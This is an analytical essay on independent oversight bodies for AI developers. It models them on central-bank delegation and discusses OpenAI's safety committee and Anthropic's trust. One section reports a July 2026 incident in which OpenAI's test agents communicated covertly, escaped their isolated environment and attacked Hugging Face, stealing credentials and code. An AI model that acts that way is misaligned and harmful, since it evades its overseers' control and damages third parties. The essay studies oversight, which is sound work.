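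A developer could use this by appointing people who have already said publicly which risks they would accept, and by publishing their votes and reasons. But members may change their views in office, and candidates who want the job may exaggerate their caution or hide it. A record of personal sacrifice, such as resigning over a release, would be harder to fake than a statement of values.

### Two reasons to want cautious members

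So far the developer has judged the body by the developer's own loss. It appoints people more cautious than itself because it wants to keep to its own plan. That plan is also the standard for judging the body, so the body fails if it blocks a release that the developer would have allowed when making the promise.

This gives little protection if the plan is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on whether they had promised to halt development when their safeguards proved insufficient. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. Meta's commitment to stop was clear, but it covered only AI models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a danger that already existed elsewhere might not count. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily" shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so a body could enforce that promise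 as written and never have to stop anything. The grades date from December 2025, before Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause.

Another reason for cautious members is to protect people outside the company, since a developer that bears little of the harm may want too much risk from the start. Suppose the public gives benefits half the weight the developer does. With k and v still at 1, the best body for the public has n of about 0.19 instead of 0.31. If k were 0, the developer would want n = 1, but the public would still want a body more cautious than the developer, with n = 0.5.

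If the temptation is strong, the developer might still accept the body the public would choose, which has n = 0.19. Its loss under that body is about 0.88, only slightly more than the 0.87 under the body it likes best, compared with 1.25 when it decides alone. If k = 0, the developer's loss is 0.28 under the public's choice and 0.25 when it decides alone, so it has no selfish reason to agree. A voluntary body can therefore serve the public to some extent, but only as a by-product of solving the developer's own problem.

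### Whose preferences should set the standard?

Rogoff measured the banker's success by society's own objectives, and Athey and colleagues assumed that everybody agreed on those objectives. People don't agree on the objectives for frontier AI. A patient waiting for a new drug may accept a risk from faster research that a healthy person wouldn't. People in countries with no frontier developer may share the dangers of a release but receive few of the profits.

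Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, objected that most arguments for independent central banks rely entirely on economics, which he considered far from enough to give them a proper place in a constitutional democracy. His objection applies more strongly to a body that a company sets up for itself. Rost found that developers' voluntary commitments have no democratic authorisation and that the people affected cannot contest a release. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways that some observers thought weakened it, no outside body could demand a justification. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) concludes that society has to solve the problem of control and can't leave it to the companies alone.

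The strength of this objection depends on the body's purpose. If the body exists to hold a developer to its own promise, the developer can set the standard by writing down in January what risk it means to accept. Members who enforce that standard, like auditors, don't need a public mandate. If the body exists to protect everyone else, its members need some authority to decide how much weight to give other people's interests. Otherwise the company has replaced its managers' preferences with those of a few people it chose.

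Elected politicians could set the standard or appoint the members, but their choice might not match the best n either. According to Evans and colleagues, David Baron found that majority voting among legislators can produce a regulator who favours consumers so strongly that efficiency suffers. Voters may also want very different things before and after an accident. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting in law the weight or maximum risk the body should use, and leaving decisions about individual AI models to the members.

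### What inflation has that catastrophe lacks

Governments usually publish inflation figures every month, so people soon find out whether a central banker is as strict as they thought. An AI catastrophe might never happen, or might happen once. Suppose one body accepts a 1% chance of disaster with each release and a less careful one accepts 2%. After ten releases, the first has a 90% chance of a clean record and the second has 82%. Outsiders would need to see about 227 harmless releases in a row before a clean record was ten times as likely under the first body as under the second. Past success may also be a poor guide to later AI models. According to *Who Can Say No?*, a scientific panel established by the United Nations General Assembly warned that being able to prevent a critical incident now gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

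A defender of the analogy can reply that credibility in Rogoff's model comes from the banker's known preferences, so the public doesn't have to wait for results. People can also judge an oversight body by its decisions, including which releases it delayed, what evidence it asked for and whether it ever imposed a large cost on the company. Less serious incidents, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment, happen more often than disasters and give some idea of how much risk the body tolerates. This evidence is weaker than a monthly price index, so it matters more to choose members whose views are already well known.

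A central bank that has kept interest rates too low can raise them at its next meeting, but a developer that has published an AI model's weights can't recall them. *Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) traced a similar credibility problem partly to irreversible investment. A company that has built a wind farm can't easily undo that decision if the government later cuts the carbon tax. The government can still change its policy after the company has invested, whereas the decision-maker can't reverse the publication of a model's weights.

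Rogoff's equations leave this out because they treat each decision separately. If releasing an AI model would bring a benefit of 10 but had a 10% chance of causing harm of 80, releasing it now would be worth 10 − 8 = 2. If waiting meant a loss of 3 but showed for certain whether the model was dangerous, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, so even someone with the developer's own preferences should wait. But if the developer kept the model on its own servers and could avert three quarters of the harm by withdrawing it, releasing it at once would be worth up to 8, which is better than waiting. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for patience whatever one's preferences, and a body can be strict about publishing weights while allowing a limited release that it can reverse. Some dangers also appear only when people use a system, so a limited release may reveal more than further delay.

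### Do developers really face this temptation?

Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted that central bankers behave as the theory assumes. In lectures published in 1998 as *Central Banking in Theory and Practice*, he argued that they don't try to push unemployment below the level the economy can sustain, even though they are free to. In the notation used here, he thought k was close to 0. If he was right, the case for a banker with unusual preferences largely disappears, because the best n then equals m.

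*Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac, Rogoff and colleagues, offers a partial reply. In its model, the central bank can't commit itself, and inflation can overshoot for a long time after certain permanent changes in the economy. Society ends up much worse off than if the bank kept to an inflation target. But the paper assumes the lack of commitment. It shows how much harm central bankers would do if they gave in to the temptation to inflate, which doesn't answer Blinder's point that they don't feel it.

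The temptation is easier to believe in for AI developers than for central bankers. A central banker draws the same salary whether or not firms hire more people, while managers at an AI company often own shares in it and need to raise money from investors. Rost noted that rivals can undercut a company that spends more on safety, which puts steady pressure on its commitments. In a 2026 column on interest.co.nz, Rogoff described the United States and China as locked in an AI arms race in which speed increasingly takes priority over safety. But some evidence points the other way. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without any outside body forcing it to, and Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause has innocent explanations as well as the competitive one.

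Doubt about the temptation is a reason to make the body less cautious, but not a reason to go without one. If k is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and m and v are still 1, the best n is about 0.41, so members should still give risk roughly two and a half times the weight that management does. They can be closer to management than before because there is an even chance that their extra caution will be wasted.

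Blinder's second objection may be harder to answer for AI. Many economists believed that a central bank with a reputation for fighting inflation could bring it down with fewer job losses. Danny Reviews' *Central Banking* quotes him on this theory: "I do not know a shred of evidence that supports it." For AI, the doubt is whether researchers, customers and governments would treat a developer any differently because it had a cautious oversight body. If they paid no attention, xₑ would stay the same whoever made the decision, and the developer would have nothing to gain by giving up control. Anthropic's report that rivals copied its early policy suggests that some outsiders do respond to safety promises, but it is one company's account of its own influence. Protecting the public would still be a reason to have a more cautious body, since it reduces the risk to outsiders whether or not they have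 heard of it.

*Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* raises a different worry, that economists became so concerned about politicians' bias toward inflation that they ignored the dangers of giving central bankers too much latitude. An AI oversight body might have even more latitude. Many central banks have a published inflation target, often 2%, and anyone can see when inflation is above or below it. A body told only to keep AI "safe" could reject every release without visibly failing, because no statistic would record the benefits people missed. Its founders could guard against this by requiring it to estimate the benefits lost to each delay and publish the figure with its decision.

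## Which bodies can overrule AI developers today, and what have they done?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some authority to people outside management. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release of a model. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's trustees can do that, but they choose most of the company's directors. Neither company reveals much about how these bodies work in practice. Most of what outsiders know comes from legal documents, testimony in a lawsuit, and the cyberattack that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026.

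### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the commercial business, so it didn't need the investors' consent. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, employees revolted, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was chief executive again four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

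People still dispute why the board dismissed Altman. An independent review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, but the dismissal still tested the board's formal authority. The board had the legal right to dismiss him and used it. Employees and investors then undid the decision without having to show that it was unlawful, because the board couldn't run an AI company without its researchers.

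A body that blocked a release might meet less resistance than one that dismissed a company's leader. A few weeks' delay hurts employees much less than losing a leader they support, and those who worry about the model may welcome the delay. But if the company were about to go public, a long delay could cost its staff a lot of money. A body probably benefits from having powers much milder than dismissal, because it can use them in ordinary disagreements.

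### What OpenAI's committee can do

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that the committee oversaw major releases and could delay one until the committee's safety concerns were resolved.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Because a charity controlled the business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to the change. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had first proposed ending the charity's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after both offices intervened.

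OpenAI then signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Management therefore can't override an objection just by showing that the model passed a test. This is useful when the thresholds are ambiguous or don't cover a danger that nobody foresaw when writing them.

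The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the committee's chair may not be a director of the company. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as the board. OpenAI also agreed that on safety and security matters, the company's directors would consider only its mission and not the financial interests of stockholders. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity.

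This last rule could make directors more cautious without changing how they feel about risk. The highest risk a director will accept rises with the benefit of a release, which normally includes the company's profit. Suppose her limit is 2%, like the chief executive's in the earlier example. If 60% of the benefit is profit for stockholders and she has to leave it out, her limit falls to 0.8%. But she might reason that OpenAI needs revenue to build advanced AI, and needs to build it to ensure it benefits humanity. She would then count much of the profit after all, as a means to the mission.

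It's unclear whether the committee holds a veto or a power of prior approval. The memorandum requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which suggests that a release has to wait for the committee's agreement. The power to halt a release seems more like a veto. OpenAI has not disclosed the contract, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain. Nor has it explained what it counts as a matter of "safety and security". The group wants to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

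Under these terms, the attorneys general have no say over individual releases. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and must make senior people available to meet his office every quarter. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes, and neither party can end the agreement alone. California therefore has some means of protecting the committee, but the committee still has to decide when to act.

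### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conduct. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, which had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

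The testimony shows that the committee does more than receive briefings. But, as Not For Private Gain noted, the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers. A formal request could mean a two-day delay to finish a test or a three-month delay over a serious danger. It's also unclear why management didn't resist. It may have known that the committee could halt the release anyway, or the delays may have mattered little to it. According to Kolter, management agreed to the committee's requests, so his account doesn't show what would happen if management refused.

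The informal delays suggest that when the committee requests more data, OpenAI holds the model until the review is finished. In practice, the committee's power may work more like prior approval than a veto. That would help a committee of part-time members, who may be slow to finish a review. OpenAI could confirm whether the contract works this way by publishing it.

### What did the committee know before the attack on Hugging Face?

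The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed two months of warnings inside OpenAI. Not For Private Gain compiled the timeline from OpenAI's reports, an outside investigation and the press. AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 12. An OpenAI team noticed in May but didn't understand its significance. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".

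On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the message board, and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents soon found another way to communicate, got back onto the internet and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. They stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied several of its private code repositories. OpenAI has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but acknowledged that it had not run it on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

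Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents, or whether the committee played any part in the decisions that followed. The memorandum would have allowed the committee to remain uninformed. Kolter is entitled to see safety information that goes to the company's board, but that clause gave him no right to hear about the incidents if the staff handling them never told the board. The committee could still have asked questions if its members knew there was something to ask about.

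The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was also of little use here because OpenAI was testing the models internally. The committee does oversee safety practices during development, and its approval right may have covered the decision to resume tests on July 7, depending on the contract.

Telling the committee everything might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's specialists saw the message board in May and missed what it meant, and directors reading a summary could easily have missed it too. The committee could more easily have questioned the decision to resume testing. The agents had crashed a server by then, and the committee could have asked for an explanation before the tests restarted. Even a modest rule requiring staff to report every escape from a test environment to the committee would have given it that opportunity.

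Not For Private Gain regards the attack as foreseeable and avoidable, and lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement that directors consider only the mission in safety matters. This goes further than the evidence. The incident suggests that OpenAI's staff badly underestimated a risk, but they could have done so without considering profit. It also isn't known whether the directors took part in the decisions. The group's request that OpenAI disclose what the committee knew is better justified.

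OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the attack. This is an appropriate task for the committee, but the investigation also needs to examine whether the committee itself should have learned of the danger sooner.

### The pauses, a new director and the mission report

OpenAI's later pauses and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra could be important evidence about the committee, but it isn't clear who made these decisions. OpenAI said it held back Astra because it wanted more time to meet its own standards, which would be true whether management acted alone or the committee insisted. Depending on who made it, the decision shows either that management can sometimes resist the temptation to release a model or that the committee can impose a large cost on the company. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked for a public account of when and how the committee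 had delayed or halted models.

In the same month, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. According to Stokel-Walker, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring, a second foundation director besides Kolter would not sit on the company's board. Shortly before the appointment, Not For Private Gain had complained that OpenAI had not yet named one. Christiano appears to satisfy the promise, though California's text refers to a "current" director of the foundation, which could conceivably mean someone who was already serving in 2025. Delaware required only that the foundation have two directors who are not on the company's board.

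Before Christiano joined, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. If there were no other changes, nine of eleven do now. The foundation can remove the company's directors, but most of those voting would be voting on their own removal. Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July 2026 run large companies that are OpenAI customers. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter and Christiano are not on the company's board, so they at least do not have a company director's duties.

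The committee may also be short of help. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to oversee the company. Kolter confirmed in court that the foundation made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the foundation as an overseer. A kinder reading is that Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, which an overseer doesn't necessarily need. The company has to lend the foundation whatever people and technology it reasonably requests, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. A lack of staff may therefore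 mean that the foundation hasn't asked for enough.

The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain called for the report to cover how the committee had used its authority, what resources it had and how it learned of safety incidents. The memorandum doesn't require any of that, so OpenAI could meet its obligation with a report about medicine and education that never mentions the committee.

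### Anthropic's trust and the company's founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over the company's board but no direct power over its models. The company, which began trading on the stock market on November 19, 2026, told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the Trust holds a special class of stock with which it can elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four out of seven. The stock pays the Trust nothing and has no vote on ordinary stockholder matters.

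The prospectus describes the trustees as independent, with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust is meant to have five trustees. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has a background in global health. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Shah praised his experience in law, governance and international affairs in an Anthropic statement. Another trustee is a former dean of science at Harvard. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The backgrounds of these three trustees fit that description, but trustees who mainly choose directors may not need to be able to evaluate a model themselves.

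The seven co-founders control most of what the Trust doesn't. A company they own together holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so any four can outvote all other stockholders combined. The share has no economic value, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder as also holding more than 240 million ordinary shares.

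Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, have a duty to leave stockholders' interests out of safety decisions. Anthropic has warned investors that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The warning protects directors who choose caution but doesn't require them to do so.

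### Could the trust stop a release?

Anthropic's prospectus is unclear about who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer even to the board. Under Anthropic's safety policy, management normally decides, and the Trust must approve only certain Risk Reports.

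Suppose the trustees learned that Anthropic planned to release a model next week and thought the release reckless. They could advise against it and ask the four directors they had elected to intervene. If those directors agreed, they would have a majority of the board and could instruct the chief executive to wait, then dismiss him if he refused. The trustees can't dismiss him themselves. If their directors wouldn't act, the trustees would have to replace them, and the model might be released before the new directors could stop it.

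The majority is also narrow. If the other three directors supported the release, the trustees would need all four of their directors to oppose it. If each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing with the trustees, there would be about a 66% chance that all four would. The trustees could replace anyone who disagreed, but removing a director over a single release would be drastic, and directors who expected it might stop giving honest opinions. OpenAI's committee can ask for a two-week delay without threatening anyone's job.

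Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) named its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They are closer to the company's decisions than the trustees are. But as company directors they also have a duty to consider the stockholders, unlike Kolter, who is a director only of the foundation.

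Anthropic's accounts of the Trust describe it as choosing directors and advising the company's leaders. They include nothing like Kolter's testimony about particular delays. This may reflect how the Trust works. If it chose cautious directors and they persuaded management to wait, outsiders would see only a model released a little later.

### Who can change Anthropic's arrangement?

Anthropic designed the Trust so that others could alter it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described the original rules. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. This was a "failsafe" in case the trustees behaved badly, and the required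 majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, focused on the stockholders' power to act alone, since trustees whom stockholders can overrule may have much less power than they seem to.

Anthropic has since created new classes of stock, so the old rules may no longer be a good guide. Stokel-Walker reported that changes to the structure now need substantial agreement among several parties. Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock with voting rights only on limited matters.

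If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its employees a formal power that OpenAI's employees lacked in November 2023, when they helped bring Altman back by revolting. Anthropic's employees could lawfully join the founders in voting against the trustees, or protect the trustees by refusing to. The outcome might then depend largely on what the employees thought of a particular model and how much they expected to earn from it.

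The Trust may gain power as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. The Standard reported that when most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. But that could be many years away, and Anthropic may have to make its most dangerous decisions about AI while the founders are still there.

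### OpenAI and Anthropic compared with their rivals

| Company | Body outside management | Power over a release | Who chooses the company's directors | Known use of its power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation | Can halt it, even if the model meets the company's thresholds | The foundation's board | Two formal requests for delay (sworn testimony) |
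| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Indirect, through the directors it elects; must approve certain Risk Reports | The Trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote for the rest | Choosing directors and advising leaders (company's account) |
| Google DeepMind | No comparable body known | – | Its parent company, Alphabet | – |
| Meta | No comparable body known | – | Mark Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | – |
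| xAI | No comparable body known | – | SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs | – |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks, but these are promises by management. Meta's and xAI's are worded loosely, which leaves both companies considerable room to continue.

Like ordinary boards of directors, these companies' boards can overrule the chief executive and halt a model, but whether the directors could keep their seats afterward depends on who elects them. Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds most of its votes, so directors who stopped a release against his wishes could lose their seats at the next election. Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times.

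## What keeps the developer from taking the authority back or filling the body with allies?

A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to get rid of the body that can stop it. The economist Bennett McCallum raised this problem for central banks in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). A government that can't resist inflation will also be tempted to interfere with the strict central banker it appointed, so contracts between the two "merely relocate" the temptation. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, spelled out the other half of the objection. If the government could bind itself to leave the banker alone, it could bind itself to low inflation the same way and wouldn't need the banker.

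The objection is weaker for a company than for a government. As Perino noted, a government's unrivalled authority makes it hard for anyone to make it keep its promises. An AI developer can't rewrite contract law, so it can sign an agreement that a court will enforce against it. Such an agreement only helps if somebody has both the right and a reason to sue.

A developer also has reason to bind itself more tightly to a body than to a fixed rule. Suppose it can foresee ten ways next year might go, and holding the model back would be right in eight of them. A permanent ban on release would be wrong in the other two, so the developer will want a way out of it. A body could approve the release in those two cases, so the developer takes less risk by making the body's powers permanent. Perino proved a version of this for a government that pays a firm to carry out a project of uncertain value. The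 government invests more in making its promise hard to break when an official can adjust the payment to what the project turns out to be worth. If the official ignores new information, or if everyone knows the best payment from the start, delegation adds nothing and McCallum is right.

### What if undoing the delegation is costly?

*Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Jensen 1997) models a government that can undo its delegation only at a cost. The government announces how it will penalize the central banker for inflation. Workers and firms then agree on wages, the government decides whether to change the penalty, and the banker sets inflation.

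These steps fit the earlier example of a decision-maker who shares the developer's preferences but pays a personal penalty for each unit of extra risk. A penalty of 1 removed the extra risk, on the assumption that the developer couldn't change it. Suppose instead that changing the penalty by z costs the developer ½cz² in legal fees, resignations and bad publicity. If nothing unforeseen happens, the extra risk is

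x = mk / [1 + c(1 + m)²].

This adapts a formula that Rotondi (2000), in a paper also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, gives for Jensen's model. With m and k equal to 1, the extra risk is 1 if the developer can change the penalty freely (c = 0), 0.5 if c is 0.25, and 0.2 if c is 1. It never reaches zero, because a small enough change is always easy to make. When c is 1, the developer announces a penalty of 1.2 in January and cuts it to 0.8 in September, and outsiders expect the cut.

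Jensen also found that a costly penalty arrangement can weaken a developer's other reasons for keeping its word. Suppose the developer faces the same choice with every new model, and outsiders respond to a broken promise by distrusting it for one model. Without the arrangement, the developer gains 0.25 now by breaking its promise and loses 0.50 on the next model, so it keeps its word if it gives the next model at least half the weight of this one. With the arrangement and c at 1, it gains about 0.08 and loses only 0.10, so it has to give the next model at least 0.83 of the weight. Losing outsiders' trust hurts the developer less because the arrangement still limits some of the extra risk afterwards.

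Rotondi objected that Jensen had left out the central banker's own reputation. A banker who wants a reputation for low inflation may announce a target and keep to it whatever the government does, which reduces what the government can gain by interfering. It may then be enough to make interference very difficult without making it impossible. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, likewise concluded that delegation can sustain zero inflation in some economies that give the future too little weight to achieve it otherwise. This is a reason to choose members with reputations outside the company. A professor who has publicly promised to apply a certain standard would be embarrassed to abandon it because the developer changed her contract.

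Bilbiie (2006) was more pessimistic. In *Deus ex machina*, he argued that a government that knows its own incentives will choose a weak arrangement from the start rather than set up a strong one and dismantle it later. Making the arrangement hard to revise only postpones the problem unless the government is infinitely averse to changing it. If he is right, outsiders should look for weaknesses in a body's founding documents as well as in later amendments.

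The people who create a body may not be the ones it will restrain. Gilardi (2007) lists political uncertainty among the explanations for independent regulators. A government that expects to lose office may want to protect its policies from its successors. The founders of an AI company may trust themselves but worry about a future chief executive, or about investors who later gain control. That would give them a reason to create a strong body, provided they also gave up their own power to abolish it.

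The risk a developer takes by interfering depends partly on who would object. According to Rotondi, the economist Adam Posen argued that legal independence isn't enough, and that a central bank needs a group in society committed to defending it, such as the financial community. Posen's evidence was controversial, but OpenAI's directors lacked such a group among the staff and investors in November 2023. A new body might do better if it published its decisions and built some support among researchers before its first serious dispute.

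### Overruling the body at a fixed price

It may be impossible to make the body completely untouchable, so a developer could deliberately keep the right to overrule it, with a penalty for using that right. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, proposed this for central banks. A government appoints a conservative central banker but incurs a penalty if it dismisses her. In ordinary times, the penalty is worse for the government than putting up with her decision. In an extreme shock, she knows the government would dismiss her for holding firm, so she gives way.

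Suppose an AI developer would lose $100 million by overruling its oversight body. Each week of delay normally costs the developer $10 million, so when the body asks for four weeks, the developer accepts a loss of $40 million. Then a rival launches a similar model, and each week of delay costs $50 million. Four weeks would now cost $200 million, so the developer would rather overrule the body and release the model. The body foresees this and asks for less than two weeks, and the developer agrees. Outsiders see that the body has never been overruled, but they can't learn much from that about how long a delay it would have demanded if nobody could overrule it.

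It makes sense for a central bank to yield in extreme cases, because that is when a very strict banker does the most damage. In AI, it depends on what would be lost by waiting. If only an unreleased model could stop a wave of cyberattacks, the body probably should give way. But a developer also loses a lot by waiting when its model is far more capable than anything its rivals have, since customers will pay a great deal for it. Such a model may also be unusually dangerous. Even if the extra two weeks of testing would prevent an expected harm to the public of 1,000, the developer can still avoid the testing by paying 100.

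A fixed penalty for overruling the body is a poor fit for the most capable models, unless the power to overrule is also limited. The agreement could let management overrule the body on most models by explaining its decision publicly, but require a public authority's consent for any model at the company's highest danger level. It could also restrict emergency releases to models that stay on the developer's servers, and end them after thirty days unless the body approves. Management could then help a hospital under attack, but could not use the emergency to publish the model's weights. If the penalty is a sum of money, it should rise with the company's revenue, since a fine that worries a small company may be trivial once the company has grown for ten years.

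### Regaining control without a repeal

Abolishing a safety body attracts attention, so a developer that wants control back would probably try something less noticeable. In 2010, members of the United States Congress proposed that politicians appoint the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks, or that the presidents lose their votes on monetary policy. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, observed that these presidents tended to be tougher on inflation and better insulated from political pressure than the governors in Washington. Either change could have loosened monetary policy without formally ending the Fed's independence.

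An AI developer has at least seven such methods.

| Method | Protection | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint allies, or leave seats empty | Members choose their successors | Choose sympathetic first members |
| Dismiss members | Fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for misconduct | Press members to resign |
| Reward members | Flat pay and a ban on holding equity | Promise them a job later |
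| Cut the budget | An endowment paid in advance | Refuse computing power for tests |
| Narrow the mandate | Changes need the body's consent and notice to a public authority | Read the existing words narrowly |
| Withhold information | Staff must report certain events directly to the body | Bury the important facts in a long report |
| Move work outside the body's scope | The scope covers affiliates and depends on what a model can do | Build something the definition didn't foresee |

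Letting members choose their successors takes later appointments away from the developer, but someone still has to choose the first members. Stokel-Walker reported that Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Law scholar Kevin Frazier told him that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." A university or scientific academy could nominate some of the first members to reduce the developer's influence. In companies where management appoints an internal safety panel, Caputo proposes that the board ratify the choices.

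Members need long terms for a reason McCallum gave for central banks. Looser monetary policy raises employment within a few months but raises inflation a year or two later, so impatient policymakers tend to choose inflationary policies. An AI release also brings in revenue at once, while the harm may take years to appear, so a member who expects to leave in twelve months may never have to answer for it. Terms should also be non-renewable, because a member hoping for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

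Banning members from owning equity in the developer removes the most direct financial pressure on them. If a member owned $2 million of the developer's stock and a delay would cut its price by 5%, voting for the delay would cost the member $100,000. The ban should extend to customers and suppliers whose business depends on the developer, and to jobs with the developer for some years after a member leaves the body.

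Funding the body itself raises a similar difficulty. Caputo suggested setting aside funds that don't depend on the company's continued growth, so that safety staff could oppose the chief executive without risking their livelihoods. At an annual return of 4%, a body that spent $10 million a year would need an endowment of $250 million. That is a lot for a body that may rarely block anything, but a developer could reasonably pay it in over several years if the contract fixed the amounts.

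A developer that sets the danger thresholds for its own models could narrow its oversight body's mandate by raising the threshold at which the body gets involved, while leaving the body's powers untouched. New Zealand's government had the same opportunity under the Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which let it dismiss the head of the central bank if inflation went too high. Walsh (1995), in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, considered this close to the best possible dismissal rule, except that the government could renegotiate the inflation target and so had an incentive to set the limit too high.

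The last two methods, withholding information and moving work, are harder to prevent because they may look like ordinary management. A developer might train a model at a subsidiary, license it to a partner, or describe a wide release as a test. Withholding information would be harder if safety teams reported directly to the board and were protected against removal, as Caputo recommended, because an overseer would then have a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control.

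If other protections fail, members can resign in protest. In 2022, nine members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced, without consulting them, that it planned to put Taser-equipped drones in schools. Resigning draws attention to a dispute, but it also leaves seats for the company to fill, unless members can choose their own successors before they go.

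### Choosing members who stay cautious

Protection from interference doesn't make members cautious. Appointing people with a record of cautious decisions helps, but a developer that controls the shortlist can use the same records to find lenient candidates. Beetsma and Jensen's *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences* compares two ways of guiding a central banker whose preferences are uncertain. A contract that penalized inflation worked better than an inflation target, and a combination of the two worked best.

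A legal duty can require members to decide in a particular way, whatever they would prefer. OpenAI's directors, for example, must leave stockholders' interests out of safety decisions. But how well a duty works depends on who can enforce it. Stockholders can usually sue directors for neglecting their duties, though those who expect to profit from a release have little reason to complain that the directors took too much risk. A duty to the public works better if a public official can enforce it in court, as a state attorney general can with a charity.

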